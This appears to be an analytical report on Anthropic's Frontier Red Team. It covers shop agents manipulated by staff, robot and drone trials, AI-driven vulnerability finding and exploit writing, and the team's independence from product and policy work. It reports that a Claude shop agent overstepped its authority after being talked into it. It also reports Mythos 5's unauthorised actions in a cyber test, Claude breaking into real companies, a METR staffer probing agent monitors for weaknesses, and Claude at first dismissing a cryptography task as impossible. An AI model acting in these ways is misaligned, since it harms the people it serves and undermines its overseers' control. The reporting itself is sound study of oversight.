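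Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

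The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic had also changed the tools and instructions, and the customers had begun to tire of haggling.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a vote had gone a certain way, and it announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the chief executive.

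Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. For a red team, this is a security problem, because people got an AI agent to act against its owner's interests just by talking to it. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, and they found creative ways to get things for free.

### From a robot dog to a drone

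People did all the physical work in the shop, but Project Fetch, in August 2025, used a four-legged robot. According to Ilie and colleagues, the team randomly divided eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, into two groups of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each group had a day to get the robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with software they had written, and finally without any human steering.

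The group with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other group six. On the four programming tasks that both groups finished, the group with Claude took 181 minutes and the other 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the advice online was wrong. The group without Claude gave up on the easiest method too soon, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint, so the measured difference probably understates Claude's benefit. Neither group got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

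The group with Claude also made the day's most dangerous mistake. They told their robot to walk forward at a metre a second for five seconds, but the other group's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off.

The result is weak evidence about anyone else, because there were only two groups and all their members used Claude every day at work. Anthropic drew a broader prediction from it, which the team could check: "uplift often precedes autonomy," meaning that a model can often later do alone what it can help people do today.

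In June 2026 Ilie and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had finished the same four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three attempts. That was about 19 times as fast as the people with Claude and 38 times as fast as those without. The model's only human help came from a researcher who plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved its commands. Ten months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to the robot. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball, because it nudged the ball too clumsily and couldn't correct its course as people do.

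The prediction therefore held for writing the software but not yet for moving things. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found the same split across several kinds of robot, most of them simulated. When models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5 percent of a set of kitchen tasks. No model got a humanoid robot up off the floor. The models did much better when they could instruct a separate controller already trained to handle the movement. They were also too slow to control some robots directly. Keeping a walking robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move.

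A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, tested whether an AI model could fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph and follow them. Andon Labs wrote the test, ran it on 15 models from three companies and didn't give Anthropic access to it. The models had to match software that Andon's staff had written with the help of AI. Claude Fable 5 matched it on four of the five parts in its best runs, but on average it matched only three. With a real drone, it followed the person more closely than Andon's software did, but then flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

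The models could not yet turn video of the office into an accurate map. Anthropic expects that once they can, the whole task will suddenly become feasible. That seems likely for this office, but the drone flew slowly, indoors and on a single floor plan. The team had moved from tasks with beach balls to surveillance in about a year, and in September 2026 it published its tests of conventional weapons.

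### The turn towards defence

In October 2025, Anthropic announced in *Building AI for cyber defenders* that it had assigned researchers to make Claude better at finding and fixing software flaws. Until then, Claude's hacking skills had been a by-product of general progress. The post carries the red team's label but credits the work only to "a small research team". The researchers avoided training that would clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware. This restriction is sensible, but it only weakly separates defence from attack, because attackers also start by finding flaws.

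The first result was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 76.5 percent of the Cybench exercises when given ten attempts at each, about twice as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved six months before. On CyberGym, a test that uses real open-source programs, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of the programs with one attempt at each, and in more than 33 percent with 30 attempts. Thirty attempts cost about $45.

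Claude was much worse at fixing flaws. Only 15 percent of its patches matched the ones people had written. The true success rate may be higher, since there is often more than one way to fix a flaw, and another copy of Claude did the grading. Still, models could already find flaws far more easily than they could fix them, and that gap became the main difficulty in everything the team did next.

The team also worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory runs a realistic model of a water treatment plant for the federal cybersecurity agency, and its staff imitate known attacks on the plant to test its defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how the laboratory's staff built software in the summer of 2025 that let Claude Sonnet 4 carry out these attacks from plain-English instructions. The laboratory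 estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

That figure is rough because nobody seems to have timed a human team on the same job. Anthropic supplied the model, and the laboratory supplied the plant, the expertise and the software. In one run, a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method without a prompt. Defenders want that resourcefulness in a practice attack, but it also makes the model dangerous in a real one.

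By February 2026 this research had led to a product, Claude Code Security, which scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests fixes. At its launch, Anthropic credited the Frontier Red Team with the contests and the laboratory partnership that had led up to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the product drew on more than a year of the team's research and that the team still had about 15 researchers. The team had added work on robots, shops and defensive software without growing noticeably.

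### Firefox

The Firefox work began as an attempt to write a harder test, because by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving everything in CyberGym. The team collected old security flaws from the Firefox browser and asked Claude to find them again. Opus 4.6 found a surprisingly high share. But those flaws were already public, and the model might have learned about them in training, so the researchers asked it to look for new ones in the current version. Logan Graham said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that the team had picked Firefox because few open-source programs are as secure or as thoroughly tested.

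Claude reported its first serious flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, count 22 security vulnerabilities among them. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox during 2025. The other 90 or so reports were about crashes and logic errors.

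Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* is valuable as an account from outside Anthropic. It says that AI-generated bug reports have often been wrong and wasted maintainers' time, but that Anthropic's were different because each came with a small test case that engineers could run themselves. It also says that Claude found kinds of logic errors that years of automated testing had missed. Mozilla names the Frontier Red Team as the group that approached it, so the team's part in this project is unusually well documented.

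The team then tested whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and only in a test version of the browser without some of its normal protections. Anthropic took this as good news for defenders, who need only to find flaws, but warned that the gap between finding and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and it closed after about a month.

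### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The technical assessment lists the red team's Newton Cheng and Keane Lucas among its lead authors and Graham among its other contributors. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

A test on about a thousand open-source projects showed a similar jump. It grades the worst crash a model can cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 means the attacker takes full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 had reached level 3 once and never gone higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

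The model also reduced the need for security expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this. The researchers attribute its abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other companies' models will probably develop them too.

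Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, quoted by TechSpot, said the reason was its cybersecurity capabilities. In May, Cheng and colleagues said they had been most worried that the model could build the separate pieces of an attack and also combine them into a complete one.

Outside testers broadly agreed that the model's capabilities had jumped, but were more cautious about the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" at a time when all the leading models were improving quickly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the British institute also found the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Epoch AI checked Anthropic's claims against about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded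 that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. These findings supported the team's central claim, though breaking one program is much easier than breaking into a defended organisation.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders the model first. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The red team's research prompted the project and supplied the examples in the announcement, but it is a company-wide programme.

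The first results came on May 22, when the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

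The total of 10,000 is somewhat uncertain, because readers can't tell how thoroughly each partner checked its own findings. Checking mattered in Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, where people examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had said. If the partners' total had come straight from the model, the 62 percent rate would reduce it to about 6,200, still a very large number for one month.

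Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Glasswing had shown that a company could give defenders a head start, but the volunteers who maintained the software had limited time to use it.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. It also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards good enough for a general release.

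The restriction didn't last long. In June the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to the successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but by September anyone could use Fable 5.1, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5.1. On October 6 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. The emergency measure for one model had become a standing system for deciding who gets the less restricted versions.

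### Scanners, proofs and ciphers

In its later defensive projects, the team tries to deal with the backlog. Its scanner for open-source software is voluntary, so maintainers who have no time for more reports needn't sign up. Formal verification is more ambitious and involves proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. Unlike a search for flaws, a proof can rule out a whole class of them, provided people choose the right property to prove. The work used to take specialists so long that it was impractical for most projects, so the team's report of proofs for more than 100 libraries in a few weeks is important.

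The team sometimes tests other developers' models, and by November it had published a warning about the Chinese model GLM-5.3. That was within the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had predicted in June, although a model can be strong at hacking without matching Mythos Preview.

The team also returned to offensive work, this time in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published under the team's label in July, describes two results from Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use. One is an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

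The other result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer. Claude sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. The people involved weren't experts in the relevant branches of cryptography and mostly managed the work. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try to improve on the AES attacks, saying this was impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. It then found the main idea in three days. As with software flaws, people had become the bottleneck, and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES attack was correct.

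By November the team's page also listed an explanation of where the constants in a popular cryptographic standard had come from, and FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular AI model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, from the end of that month, are separate from the July work on HAWK, which is also based on lattices. The team's authorship of the July work isn't evidence that it produced the November results.

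### Biology and the mission's wording

In 2025, the team's blog listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. By November 2026, the team's page on Anthropic's main website listed "national security" between cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Biology, the subject the team started with, is no longer listed separately. It may now fall under "national security", along with the newer work on conventional weapons and surveillance drones, since the blog had already used that phrase as the heading for all three subjects. The two lists also come from different pages, so the later one is not necessarily a revision of the earlier one.

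Other evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Graham still named biosecurity as one of his team's subjects in December 2025, but the 2026 advertisement for a manager of biological testing was for a job in Safeguards. Anthropic published its biology results for Mythos 5.1 under the company's name rather than one team's.

None of this establishes that the Safeguards group came from the Frontier Red Team, or that the red team has stopped working on the subject. The two could be sharing the work, as they do in cybersecurity.

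## Does its place in the company affect its independence?

The Frontier Red Team belongs to the part of Anthropic that informs governments and the public, which is separate from the part that builds and sells Claude. This gives the testers some distance from product launches but also ties their work to the company's political interests.

### Whom the team answers to

In September 2025 the team was in Anthropic's policy division, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Goldman reported that the company's other safety and security teams, including Safeguards, were under its technical leadership.

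The arrangement changed on March 11, 2026, when Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Clark took charge of the institute as Head of Public Benefit, and the team moved there with him. Public Policy became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs. According to Anthropic, her staff work on subjects where the company already has a position, such as export controls, energy costs and transparency rules for AI models.

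The team therefore kept its boss but is no longer in the same organisation as the people who argue for Anthropic's policies. No later change appears to be public as of early December 2026. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement whether Logan Graham reports directly to Clark.

The team is only partly separate from policy work. Anthropic's team page, *Frontier Red Team*, includes "bridging research and policy" in the job, which means turning technical findings into evidence for officials and industry. Four months after the split, Graham called on Fox Business for industry-wide safety standards, as Revell reported. He may be right that the industry needs them, but he was still campaigning for a particular response to the danger he measures.

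### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's red teaming feeds into its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations. Goldman reported in September 2025 that the red teams at both companies sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did, though either company may have reorganised since.

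Testers who sit near the researchers probably hear about a new model's abilities sooner and can influence its training more easily, but their managers are also more likely to be responsible for finishing the model. It isn't clear whether testers are more independent there or elsewhere in the company, and no public evidence shows that either placement has produced more honest results.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

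On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. By that measure, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in late 2026.

### What the arrangement has going for it

Suppose a biology trial gives an ambiguous result two weeks before a model's launch. A tester whose manager has to deliver the model on time will feel some pressure to call the result reassuring. That pressure should be weaker if the manager runs a research institute instead, but it doesn't disappear, because the chief executive is responsible for both the institute and the launch.

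Clark gave Goldman a different reason for putting the team under policy, which he called a "very intentional decision". He said the team produces evidence to guide both the company's choices and public debate. A team within product development might guide the company well but never contribute to public debate.

Anthropic now makes a similar argument for the whole institute. It says the institute can see information that only the builders of frontier AI have, and promises to report "candidly" on what it learns. This benefits the public if Anthropic keeps the promise. For example, outsiders couldn't have discovered by themselves what Claude Mythos Preview could do before Anthropic gave anyone access to it.

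Clark's seniority may also help. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company. Clark is one of the seven, so a worried tester has a manager whom the chief executive can't easily ignore. But he also has as much reason as almost anyone to want Anthropic to succeed.

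### Safety as strategy

Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. In her view, putting the team under policy means treating catastrophic risks as political and reputational problems as well as technical ones. She thought the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that it showed how safety talk "doubles as strategy".

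Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defence technology executive, said that companies gain leverage by making safety and transparency central to their strategy, because they earn credibility with regulators, help write the rules and get access to the most valuable government work. She meant this largely as praise. Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council in July 2025, with former senators and senior defence officials among its members.

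Clark has acknowledged the commercial side of the team's work. He told Goldman he expected it to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he said its main purpose was to produce safety insights. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly described the institute as an extension of Anthropic's brand as the responsible AI company. Clark replied that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits, and that he wanted to get Anthropic ahead of the next big question.

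A team close to product managers would be tempted to play down danger, while one close to policy staff might be tempted to play it up, because alarming results support the case for regulation and for listening to Anthropic. The most convenient message for the company is that AI in general is dangerous and that Anthropic is handling it well.

Some of the team's publications do fit that message. Its warning about GLM-5.3, for example, concerns a Chinese competitor's model, and Anthropic supports restricting chip exports to China. But the warning can be useful to Anthropic and still be correct. Anthropic also used the team's label to publish its disclosure that Claude had broken into real companies, even though the disclosure was poor advertising.

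Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further, accusing Amodei of using fear about AI safety to get rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals, which economists call regulatory capture. Huang also claimed that Amodei wanted to "control the entire industry". Amodei called this "an outrageous lie" and a "bad-faith distortion".

Huang isn't a neutral judge, because Nvidia would lose sales under the export controls that Anthropic wants. Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei says that the company played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in autumn 2026 would have overridden a lot of state law. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that passing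 it would be better than passing nothing.

None of this shows that the team's test results are wrong. Huang's charge is about motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. But the charge is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the tests.

Anthropic's reputation for safety also hasn't reliably won it political support in Washington. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, President Trump announced that the government would cancel its contract with the company. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*.

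By the time the institute opened, Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President. The Decoder reported that Clark said he had "no concerns" about funding for research. The dispute weakens the idea that the team's work simply gains Anthropic influence, but it doesn't refute Weedon, because a strategy for gaining influence can fail.

### Would Anthropic put its business second?

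Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, proposed a test in Goldman's article. He asked whether Anthropic would accept a cost to its business when its policy team, which then included the Frontier Red Team, had good reason to warn of a danger to national security. He said nobody could know the answer yet. There is more evidence now, but it is clear in only a few cases that the team raised the concern and that acting on it cost the company much.

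The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 meets the first condition but only barely the second. It shows that the team could get the company to listen when the consequence was a short delay.

Anthropic's restrictions on biology cost more, because they also block legitimate scientists for as long as they are in place. In October 2026, Amodei listed them among safety decisions that had been very costly commercially, and said worrying results in uplift trials were one reason for them. The team's tests of Claude Opus 4 led to the first of these protections, which is fairly good evidence that its findings can change a product. The evidence is weaker because the classifiers were off for contractors' chats for eleven months.

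The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case in Anthropic's favour. The concern came from the team's research, the model was the company's best, and no rule required Anthropic to hold it back. Amodei also included this decision in his list. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices on the list had required substantial sacrifices, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them. Project Glasswing also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest companies.

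The dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk for a principle, which is some evidence of how its leaders weigh principle against revenue. But the principle concerned how customers may use Claude, and the team isn't known to have raised it. The government also believed national security required the opposite policy.

The policy change of February 2026 points the other way. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed this among the actions he thought contradicted the company's stated values, while Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The company wasn't considering a warning from the team at the time, so it didn't fail Lin's test. But the change made the test easier to fail later, because the company will have to weigh any future warning against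 what its rivals are doing.

Calvin also criticised how Anthropic handled the break-ins of 2026. The company wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. The first explanation was more convenient for a company that sells AI agents, but Anthropic's own researchers then ran experiments that undermined it, and the company published them.

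The cases show that Anthropic will delay a product, limit it or add protections because of what its testers find. There is no public case in which a warning from the team permanently stopped a product that Anthropic wanted to sell, though such a case may never have arisen.

Lin also asked whether the same leaders would still be in charge when a hard decision came. So far they are, and the founders' voting share makes it difficult for new shareholders to replace them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. He also read the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow development on its own, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

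Holding back a leading model would now cost Anthropic far more than in early 2025, because the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and listed its shares in November. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

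### Who checks from outside

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, the Frontier Red Team can't be independent, whoever manages it, because Anthropic employs its members.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute come closer to the definition. Both test Claude models before release under voluntary agreements that involve no payment, as Graham stated in December 2025 on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. The British institute showed that it will publish bad news when, on August 4, 2026, it released its own report of Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during a cyber test.

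Testing a model shortly before its release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can discover by questioning a model. Apollo wants to do this embedded work itself, but the incidents of summer 2026 support its argument because they happened during testing.

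METR has seen the most, and its access has grown quickly. For a review in 2025, it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's summary.

A larger project ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

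In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

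### What the outsiders found, and couldn't show

METR's work that autumn shows why this access is useful. In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The private version was less reassuring, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

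The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but it left out how close the company thought it was. Readers learned this because METR had seen both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

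Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason.

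For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The redaction terms announced in October are narrower, so later reports may show more of the evidence.

Some critics don't consider METR independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR also has few people to check a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

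The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. METR's published disagreements suggest that its social ties haven't silenced it, but publishing disagreements doesn't give it any power to delay a model.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government money would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but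 laws define how independent those auditors must be. Accenture also makes money helping businesses adopt AI.

Most of METR's published reviews cover automated research, sabotage by models and the monitoring of AI agents, while the Frontier Red Team is better known for its work on biology and hacking. Anthropic has named SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, as another of its evaluators for biology, and government testers have examined Claude's hacking abilities. Nobody outside the company has published a review of which tests the Frontier Red Team chooses to run, which results it leaves out and how often executives overrule it.
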